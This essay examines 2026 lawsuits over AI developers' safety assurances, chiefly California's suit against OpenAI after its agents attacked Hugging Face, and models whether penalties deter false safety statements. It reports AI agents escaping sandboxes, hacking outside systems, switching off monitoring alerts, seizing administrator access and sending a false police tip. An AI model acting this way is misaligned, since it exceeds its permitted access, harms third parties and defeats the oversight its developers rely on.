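In the week of 10 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups are Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer-rights organisation Public Citizen. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they ask for a court order against the developers but no money.

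These plaintiffs start with the developers' warnings, whereas a deception claim normally starts with the defendant's reassurances. They accept the warnings as true, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong". They quote a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

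The groups attack the developers' conduct, arguing that the developers keep building systems they know they cannot reliably control. As evidence, the groups list incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face attack. According to the news reports they cite, OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

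The plaintiffs' argument does not depend on anyone having lied, because a business practice can be unlawful or unfair under the Unfair Competition Law even if it deceives no customers. They can use the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus as evidence that the company knew of the danger, although the same warnings would help it defend against a shareholder's claim.

The groups face an early obstacle because private plaintiffs must have lost money or property through the practice they are challenging. The obvious precedent for them is a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if a practice threatens its existing mission and it spends its own resources responding. If a judge accepts that the groups can sue, the harder question will be what to order, since the five companies have different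 safeguards and have had different incidents.

Defendants in California have 30 days to answer a complaint after the plaintiff serves it, so the five developers did not yet have to reply in late November.

### California v. OpenAI: the assurances

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The word "knowingly" applies to how OpenAI built the models. The state does not need to prove that OpenAI knew its statements were misleading, since the Unfair Competition Law requires only that they were likely to deceive.

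According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report that draws on the news agency AFP, the state alleges that OpenAI broke the law by misleading consumers and the public, having inadequate security procedures, disregarding public safety, and knowingly testing a dangerous product without supervision.

The state describes OpenAI's assurances as follows:

- It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight.
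- It monitored its models robustly.
- It ran tests in sandboxes, closed computing environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage.
- It applied appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.

The claim of constant oversight looks the easiest to disprove. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI might answer that it had monitoring in place but the monitoring failed. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable customer would have understood constant oversight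 to mean that a person was watching.

The claim about sandboxes is more open to argument. Several state attorneys general had disputed it in an August letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was either secure or isolated, and added, "It was not." OpenAI can reply that the agents escaped through a software flaw, and that "isolated" describes a system's design and does not guarantee that nobody will find a flaw in it.

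In response, the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Any assurances OpenAI repeated after those signs appeared would be much harder to defend, so the dates of its statements will matter a good deal.

A defence lawyer would probably call "appropriate safeguards" and "robust monitoring" puffery. OpenAI could also argue that the models in the attack were experimental and not for sale, so no customer chose them because of the assurances. The California Attorney General seems to have anticipated this second argument, because the complaint describes the statements as misleading to OpenAI's customers as well as the public. A person choosing a chatbot may well care whether its maker tests the next one safely, but the state will have to persuade a judge that the assurances were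 part of selling the product.

### The evidence behind the suit

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The state cites other incidents to argue that the attack was not a one-off. It alleges that OpenAI's agents got into databases of code that many applications depend on, and that a swarm of them compromised OpenAI's own systems, gaining administrator-level access to critical ones. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also relies on two of OpenAI's own publications. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

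Bonta's most striking figure also came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has since called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The figure also means little without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control, which might cover anything from one forbidden web request to a coordinated break-in.

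OpenAI told Myrow that it had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state cites a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Both claims can be true, because a breach can be serious and still be less severe than an attack by 700 agents.

The 80 incidents, whatever they were, show that OpenAI's controls often failed, but they are weak evidence that it lied at any particular time. To prove a statement misleading, a plaintiff needs to know what had already happened when the company made it. Fifty losses of control before an assurance of secure testing would be damaging, but if nearly all the incidents came afterwards, they would mainly show that the problem was getting worse. The state's lawyers would need dated incident reports to tell which is true, and they say OpenAI has not handed these over.

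### The dispute over subpoenas

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state accuses the company of thwarting the investigation. It says OpenAI has supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe selected incidents in general terms. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

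OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. It could have given those briefings and still withheld the underlying records. A briefing is also a company's own account of itself, so officials who want to know whether its earlier statements were misleading need documents that were not written for them.

Much of what the state knows comes from what OpenAI chose to publish or admit. The state's lawyers make their allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove first-hand. California law lets the Attorney General ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena. A lawsuit gives the state broader access through discovery, in which OpenAI must produce relevant documents and let the state's lawyers question its staff under oath.

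The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office encouraged "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face, according to Myrow. A company that deleted its logs after such a demand would find it hard to call the deletion routine.

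### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The state has apparently not asked for SB 53's fines of up to $1 million. In the caption of its complaint, it cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Los Angeles Times, Associated Press and CyberScoop do not mention SB 53 in their accounts of the suit either, and the state requests the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

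The state could still try to use SB 53 without naming it in the caption, by relying on a breach of it under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law. If the state relies on a breach of the false-statement clause, a judge may have to decide for the first time what "materially false or misleading" means for a frontier developer and who must prove good faith. Otherwise, the first lawsuit by a US state over a frontier developer's assurances about testing will not use the clause written for such assurances.

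The state would have had a harder case under SB 53. The law's list of dangers includes autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer, but the state would also have to show that OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes concerned a danger of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The state could try to show this, since Myrow reports that it wants to prevent future AI attacks on hospitals and power grids. However, the attack on Hugging Face was far below that scale, and the Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold.

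OpenAI might also have used SB 53's good-faith exception, arguing that its engineers sincerely believed the test environment was secure and that nobody knew of the flaw. The Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent exception for statements that mislead the public, and it covers statements made before SB 53 took effect in 2026. The state says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring people that it had suitable safeguards.

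The remedies also differ, as SB 53 provides for fines while Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI works. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices and return any money or property it gained through them.

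The fines may turn out to be the smallest part. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A judge could reach a much larger sum by counting misleading communications instead. Each entity would need to have committed 40,000 violations for that sum to cancel the $200 million gain in the earlier hypothetical.

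### The public-nuisance claim

The state's second claim, public nuisance, does not require a false statement. In California, a public nuisance is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing qualifies because it puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

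California has won a large nuisance case before, over lead paint. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three companies that had sold the paint or taken over businesses that did, and the companies later settled for $305 million. They were liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The claim against OpenAI depends more on what its agents did than on what the company said. OpenAI might reply that most of the harm is still hypothetical, and that a nuisance is normally a continuing condition, such as lead paint on the walls of homes.

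The nuisance claim is awkward for verification by deterrence because a developer that had promised nothing about its sandboxes would be just as exposed. If the state wins on nuisance alone, the court will have punished OpenAI for testing unsafely without deciding whether its safety statements were misleading.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He told Associated Press that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its agents' behaviour. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals, and notified the affected organisations. He promised to keep working "constructively"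 with the Attorney General's office.

OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic's models also acted outside their limits and California has not sued Anthropic over it. That might make a judge hesitate to set rules for one company, but it does not rebut the accusation that OpenAI misled people. If every major developer knew that agents could escape, a company had more reason to be careful about assuring the public that its own agents could not.

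The reports Pusateri mentioned are evidence of OpenAI's openness, but they all came after the attack, so they are not evidence that the earlier assurances were accurate. The independent report, METR's investigation, did not cover how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote in August that "without proper safeguards" capable agents could get around technical controls. The state will presumably quote those words as an admission, although they can also be read as a general warning to the industry.

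None of the state's allegations has been tested in court. On 22 November, Bonta wrote in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### How the actions compare

| Action | What started it | What the accusers attack | Legal basis | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
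| Midas Project (February 2026) | A comparison of OpenAI's system card with its framework | Releasing a model without required safeguards, and the claim to have complied | SB 53 | No public action by the state |
| FTC inquiry (confirmed September 2026) | Disputed: before or after the Hugging Face disclosure | Nothing named in public | Presumably Section 5 of the FTC Act | Under investigation |
| Public Citizen and others (November 2026) | Incidents in which developers lost control of their models | Building systems that developers cannot control | Unfair Competition Law | Filed; no ruling |
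| California v. OpenAI (November 2026) | An attack that its victim reported | Unsafe testing, and assurances about oversight and secure sandboxes | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Filed; no ruling |

Only the Midas Project's accusation started from a safety document, and it is the only one that has produced no visible result. California's suit started because Hugging Face noticed a break-in on its servers. The Attorney General then compared OpenAI's earlier assurances with what had happened.

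The suits over ChatGPT follow a similar pattern. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot, alleging among other things that it hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice. The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe". According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's suit includes a count of fraudulent misrepresentation, names Altman personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. These states can more easily link the statement to the harm, because the people they say were injured were using the product that OpenAI had described as safe.

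In these cases, the accusers have mostly challenged developers' conduct or their statements about it. So far, nobody has brought a legal challenge over a published test score, or over a finding that a model falls short of a threshold for biological weapons, such as Anthropic's finding on CB-2. The closest anyone has come is the Midas Project's objection that OpenAI could not show GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the group's main argument was about wording. A few actions in one year don't establish a rule, and the FTC's inquiry may yet produce a case about test results.

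The timing of the Australian breach suggests that these incidents came to light largely because Hugging Face was watchful. OpenAI's agent got into the health portal in June, a month before the larger attack on Hugging Face, but the news reports that the Public Citizen plaintiffs cite date from late September. The figure of more than 80 losses of control became public through a lawsuit that followed from the July attack. If the agents had attacked a less watchful target, the state might have had no reason to ask about such incidents.

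The Hugging Face lawsuit could still show whether OpenAI's system cards described its monitoring accurately, because the state may obtain incident logs and internal messages. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". If the system cards were inaccurate, Bonta could also bring a claim under SB 53. If OpenAI settles first, most of those records will probably stay private.

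## Would the penalties produce honesty, or silence?

A developer that cares only about money tells the truth when pF > G, where p is the chance that somebody exposes a lie and a court punishes it, F is the penalty and G is the gain from lying. The earlier examples used invented numbers, but real ones exist. Economists have estimated how often corporate fraud comes to light, statutes and past cases show how large penalties get, and Anthropic's accounts make it possible to estimate G. Anthropic is a convenient example because it published detailed figures in order to sell shares, and the calculation implies nothing about its honesty.

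### How often does corporate fraud come to light?

Undetected frauds can't be counted directly. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how common they are by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies. Late that year its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed amid revelations about its accounts, and Andersen soon followed. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the books they inherited closely. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for other companies like Enron.

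The researchers compared former Andersen clients with other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001, when no manager could have foreseen the extra scrutiny. If, for example, such frauds came to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the others, and fraud had been equally common in both groups, then ordinary scrutiny was finding at most a third of it. The true share could be lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too.

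Dyck and colleagues estimated that 33% of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The figure depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed and 52% for cases in which the SEC took formal action over a company's accounts. The method relies on the closer scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients received after the audit firm collapsed. It assumes that these companies had been no more dishonest than others, which earlier research on Andersen's audits supports. Dyck and colleagues concluded that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. That figure is based on alleged frauds, since the companies had settled before any verdict.

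A third is a generous value of p for a false safety statement. Public companies have their accounts audited every year, and analysts and short-sellers can make money by finding mistakes in them. Nobody has comparable access to a biological-weapons evaluation, or a comparable reward for finding an error in it. Discovery also has to lead to liability. The 33% figure partly accounts for this, because one of the study's measures counted only lawsuits that had survived dismissal and settled for at least $3 million. But if people discovered a third of false safety statements and courts punished a third of those, p would be 11%.

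### What a two-week delay is worth

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That averages $184 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Two weeks of revenue comes to about $2.6 billion.

A two-week delay to one model would cost much less than that, because the company would keep selling the others. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to cut off all access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the rest stayed on sale. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* (2026) gives a revenue projection of about $10.9 billion for that quarter, and the actual figure was higher. This is weak evidence that the suspension did little damage, since the suspension came late in the quarter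 and nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without it.

If a delay cut Anthropic's revenue by 10% for two weeks, the company would lose $258 million in sales. Most of that would also be lost profit, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing capacity whether it uses it or not. If it could cut its costs in step with its sales, it would lose only its profit margin. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts the adjusted operating margin at about 15%, so the loss would be $39 million. But customers who try a rival during the delay might stay there. Losing 1% of sales for a year, at the third quarter's rate, would cost $678 million.

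The table shows how large the penalty would have to be in each case to make honesty the better choice.

| What a two-week delay costs | G | F needed if p = 33% | F needed if p = 10% | F needed if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue, with costs falling in step | $39 million | $117 million | $387 million | $3.9 billion |
| 10% of revenue, with costs unchanged | $258 million | $782 million | $2.6 billion | $26 billion |
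| 1% of revenue for a whole year | $678 million | $2.1 billion | $6.8 billion | $68 billion |
| All revenue | $2.6 billion | $7.8 billion | $26 billion | $258 billion |

The second row is the most plausible starting point, and its G is close to the $200 million in the earlier hypothetical. The row assumes a delay of only two weeks, but new safeguards might take six months, which would multiply its figures by 13.

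### How the penalties compare

Under the second row's assumptions, each day of delay costs $18.4 million. The next table shows, for some real penalties, the longest delay that a developer would accept rather than lie if p is 33%.

| Penalty | Size | Average cost of a lie | Longest delay for which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $330,000 | 26 minutes |
| Average legal penalty for false accounts, 1978–2002 | $23.5 million | $7.8 million | 10 hours |
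| EU fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | $45 million | 2.5 days |
| Massey Energy's settlement with its shareholders | $265 million | $87 million | 5 days |
| EU fine of 3% of revenue of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $500 million | 27 days |
| Average loss of reputation for false accounts, at a company worth $1 trillion | $250 billion | $83 billion | 12 years |

California would have to prove about 780 separate violations for SB 53's fines to deter a lie that saved two weeks. Even in the table's lowest case, where G is $39 million, it would have to prove 117.

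The EU's fine appears twice because it depends on the previous financial year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine will be eleven times as large in 2027 as in 2026. When a company grows this fast, a fine based on last year's turnover is small relative to its revenue when it decides whether to lie. The fine applies only to false answers to the European Commission, though the Commission's power to demand documents should raise p.

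### Would customers and investors punish a lie?

The last row of the table comes from *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which covers all 585 US enforcement actions for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2002. Companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the misconduct became public. The paper attributes about a quarter of that loss to investors correcting for the false accounts and 9% of it to expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds, about 25% of the company's value, was lost reputation, meaning that investors expected the company to sell less and pay more to borrow. The company itself faced fines or settlements in only 231 of the cases, so in most of them its only financial punishment came from the market.

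If anything like this happened to a developer that lied about safety, the size of the fines would hardly matter. CBS News reported before the listing that investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. On the middle assumptions, a fall of less than 0.1% in the value of such a company would be enough to deter a lie that saved two weeks. Investors can also react without a court ruling, so the relevant p is only the chance that the lie is exposed.

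Whether a false safety statement would damage a company's reputation depends on who the victims are. The companies in the study had lied about their finances to the people who funded them, and those people demanded better terms afterwards. A false statement about biological weapons mostly endangers strangers. Karpoff and two other economists had earlier studied companies that broke environmental rules, whose victims were often strangers too. Those companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation.

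A frontier developer may suffer more than a polluter would. Karpoff and colleagues found larger losses of reputation at companies that depended more on unwritten understandings with customers and suppliers. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic over the previous year, and they have to trust it on matters they can't inspect, such as security. A bank that learned a virology score was false might also doubt the company's prompt injection figures. Officials can act on their distrust directly, as they did with Fable 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue and reputational harm among the possible results of government action.

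However, customers, like investors, may not mind that a model can do more than its developer admitted. Part of the damage from a lie could also fall on the developer's rivals. The prospectus warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If customers and officials cannot tell developers apart, they will also lose trust in the honest ones, and the liar will bear only part of the harm.

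No developer has yet been through a proven case of this kind, so the reputational loss in the calculation could be anywhere from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars. The case for deterrence depends much more on the size of that loss than on any statute.

### The people who decide, and the people who pay

The inequality treats a company as one person, but shareholders bear the fine and managers decide what to publish. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of a developer and will receive a $5 million bonus if a model ships on time. A $1 billion fine with a p of 33% costs the company $330 million on average but costs her only $330,000, so she gains by lying even though the company loses.

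Dyck and colleagues make this point about corporate fraud generally. They estimate that a detected fraud costs a company 25% of its equity value. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected loss from exposure alone is about 8% of that value. Yet they also estimate that one large company in ten commits fraud each year. Either the companies gain enormously from fraud or, more plausibly, the managers who commit it don't bear the losses.

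Penalties on individuals would address this directly, because a person cannot insure against a prison sentence like Elizabeth Holmes's or pass it on to shareholders. SB 53 punishes only the company, but directors face some risk through company law. Karpoff and colleagues noted that courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, can hold directors personally liable if a company's failure to obey the law costs shareholders money. Counting lost reputation as part of that cost would considerably increase the sums at stake.

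The inequality also assumes that the company can pay. Anthropic could afford any penalty now in force. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) reports that the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. It raised about $79 billion by selling its own shares in the listing, and Israel National News (2026) reports a further $26 billion from technology companies in a private placement. That makes about $237 billion, less whatever it has spent since June.

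Claims after a catastrophe could bankrupt a company. If an attack carried out with a model's help killed 50,000 people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the claims would come to $500 billion. Once a company is bankrupt, a worse disaster would not increase what it pays, so the threat of paying compensation gives it no extra reason to avoid a disaster that kills five million people rather than 50,000. Nobody could claim compensation after a disaster that killed everyone.

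A penalty for the false statement avoids part of this problem because a court can impose it before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody has discovered the lie. At Massey's mine and Vale's dam, investors and the SEC sued after the disasters. A penalty that depends on a disaster to expose the lie is of little use against a disaster on this scale.

### When an honest company does better to keep quiet

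Neither p nor G applies to a developer that believes its own false statement. Fear of a penalty cannot make such a developer admit an error it doesn't know about, though it may make the developer test more carefully or say less.

Call q the chance that a court penalises a developer that told the truth as it saw it. Honesty then costs qF on average, and a lie brings in G − pF. The condition for honesty becomes

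(p − q)F > G.

If a company gains $258 million by lying, and courts would punish it 33% of the time for lying and 10% of the time for an honest error, the penalty has to exceed $1.1 billion to deter the lie. It would have to exceed only $782 million if courts never punished honest companies. If courts cannot tell honest errors from lies at all, they punish both equally often and no penalty is large enough. SB 53's good-faith exception keeps the risk to honest companies low, which is a better argument for it than the industry's complaints about paperwork.

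A developer also has a third option, which is to say nothing. Call the cost of silence S. It includes the suspicion of customers and officials, and any fine for leaving out something that the law requires. An honest developer speaks only if

S > qF.

A larger penalty discourages lying but also makes it more expensive for honest companies to speak. With a $1 billion penalty and a q of just 1%, every risky sentence costs an honest company $10 million on average. A system card may be worth that if customers won't buy a model without one, but hardly any podcast interview is. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the same sentence costs $10,000. That fine is too small to silence a frontier developer or to deter it from lying. Legal fees and the prospect of handing over internal messages in discovery probably discourage candour more than the fine does.

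### Lawsuits and voluntary forecasts

Economists have studied this question in securities law, where companies choose whether to publish forecasts of their own earnings. National Law Review set out the opposing theories in 2019. Disclosing bad news early may reduce a company's legal risk, since it shortens the period for which shareholders can claim losses and starts the time limit for suing. Disclosure may instead increase the risk, since shareholders can sue over every statement.

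*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues, tests these theories using three changes in the law. One was a 1999 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, including California. It required investors to present facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was still enough elsewhere (Plausibly Exogenous, *Litigation Risk*, 2024). Companies in the western states therefore had less to fear from lawsuits. Before the ruling, they had been as likely as companies elsewhere to publish at least one earnings forecast a year. Afterwards they were 6% less likely to do so, according to CFO Dive. Three years later they were publishing an average of 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

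Houston and colleagues found the reverse when the risk of lawsuits rose. Companies issued more forecasts, and the increase was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. This is encouraging for supporters of liability, because bad news is what a legislature would want developers to report.

Evidence from derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues a company's own directors or managers on the company's behalf, points the other way. Over several years, some US states adopted "universal demand" laws, which made these suits harder to bring by requiring the shareholder to ask the board to act first. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2017) found that companies disclosed significantly more after these laws passed. They issued more forecasts, filed more voluntary reports of current events, and wrote longer discussions of their results. Fear of derivative suits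 had apparently discouraged them from disclosing as much before.

The studies are compatible if the effect depends on what shareholders can sue over. In the suits that Houston and colleagues examined, shareholders typically complain that a company hid bad news until the share price fell, so disclosing it early is a defence. In a derivative suit, they complain that directors ran the company badly, and any candid disclosure can be evidence against those directors. Both kinds of suit would threaten a frontier developer. A system card that reports weak safeguards would help protect the company against a claim that it hid bad news, but it would also help a prosecutor argue that the company's testing was reckless, as California argues about OpenAI's.

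The encouraging result on forecasts also applies less well to safety findings because of timing. A company that hides a bad quarter knows it will have to report the real figures within months, so it has reason to disclose early. A developer with doubts about a biological-weapons finding faces no such deadline. Its position is closer to the forecasters' when the danger is a cyberattack by its own agents, since the victim may notice and go public.

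Liability can change how companies write as well as how much. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies added cautionary language when the risk of lawsuits rose and did not remove it when the risk fell. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that the risk of lawsuits discouraged companies from writing readable reports. A company under legal threat may therefore publish a lot of text that gives readers little information.

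Anthropic's prospectus, which contains 93 pages of warnings, can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view of whether penalties would produce honesty or silence. The company warned investors that AI might develop "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which few companies would volunteer about their own product. But thezvi complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down the danger.

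### Would SB 53 stop developers talking about catastrophe?

When Newsom signed SB 53, one critic in an online discussion worried about its ban on false or misleading statements. If any remark about catastrophic risk could break the law, companies would be safest saying nothing, and they already had commercial reasons to avoid the subject. Public understanding would suffer most when a company's honest opinion was unpopular, because people would then be most eager to call it misleading.

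The reply was that the ban comes with disclosure requirements. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. A company that has to discuss the subject in detail cannot escape liability by saying nothing, so a penalty for false statements does more good than harm. The critic answered that companies can still keep quiet in blog posts and podcasts, which these requirements don't cover.

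Each was right about a different kind of speech. For the required documents, silence is a violation with the same maximum fine as a false statement, so S is never less than the fine for saying nothing. A developer can still meet the requirement with a vague summary. For voluntary statements, the law only makes speaking riskier. A small frontier developer must publish some basic information about a new model, such as its intended uses, but SB 53 does not require it to discuss catastrophic risk. One that discusses it anyway exposes itself to the ban on false statements.

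So far there is little sign that the penalties have made the industry's top executives say less about risk. In September 2026, eight months after the ban took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. SB 53 would cover this statement about catastrophic risk if it concerned Anthropic's own models. But one outspoken executive is weak evidence about what other companies' lawyers have cut from blog posts, and no study has yet compared what developers published before and after the law.

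### How developers have rewritten their frameworks

Companies can also say less by editing what they have published. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks, and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each was strengthened, weakened, moved or deleted.

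Companies had published an explanation for eight of the revisions. Zhu counted 392 material changes in those eight. The companies explained exactly what had changed in only 36% of cases. In another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not the change or its direction. They did not mention the remaining 30%.

Of the material changes companies made to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' explanations failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

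Several of the changes removed a number from a commitment about thresholds. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". The new text may be clearer in other ways, but without the 2x, a claim to be below the threshold is harder to disprove.

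The evidence does not show that liability caused any of this. Zhu split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. In the three completed by then, 78% of the changes weakened commitments, compared with 72% in the five later ones. If fear of SB 53 were behind the loosening, the share should have risen. But eight revisions are far too few to rule out that explanation, and companies could have anticipated the law. The share of changes that the explanations failed to identify rose slightly, from 60% to 67%, although SB 53 now requires large developers to justify every material modification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a company can explain why its framework changed without listing what changed.

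Zhu's figures have other weaknesses. He classified the changes with help from Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, and nobody else checked the results by hand. He also designed the rules and settled the disputed cases himself. Independent runs of the models agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less well on whether a company had announced it fully or only in part. Zhu does not claim that any company meant to hide anything. Someone summarizing a revision may simply describe the additions they are proud of.

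### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, the largest revision, was published in February 2026. It dropped this well-known promise and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes the old commitment as the only line in the policy that worked as a brake. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one, and the rest were additions.

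One possible explanation is legal. Eight weeks earlier, SB 53 had made it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. A pledge to pause is expensive to keep, and once a model crosses the pledge's threshold, outsiders can fairly easily see if the developer breaks it. A cautious lawyer would therefore want the pledge removed.

The facts fit other explanations at least as well. Anthropic's published account argued at length that the company should not bind itself when its competitors would not, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from April, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic already had a separate compliance framework for SB 53. The February version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* notes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but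 is not designed to cover them all. If the law enforces the compliance framework rather than the policy, removing a pledge from the policy changed the company's exposure very little. A maximum fine of $1 million would also be a weak reason for a company of this size to rewrite its main safety policy. The revision also gave critics more to check by adding regular risk reports and a commitment to seek outside review of them. No public document shows that fear of liability played a part.

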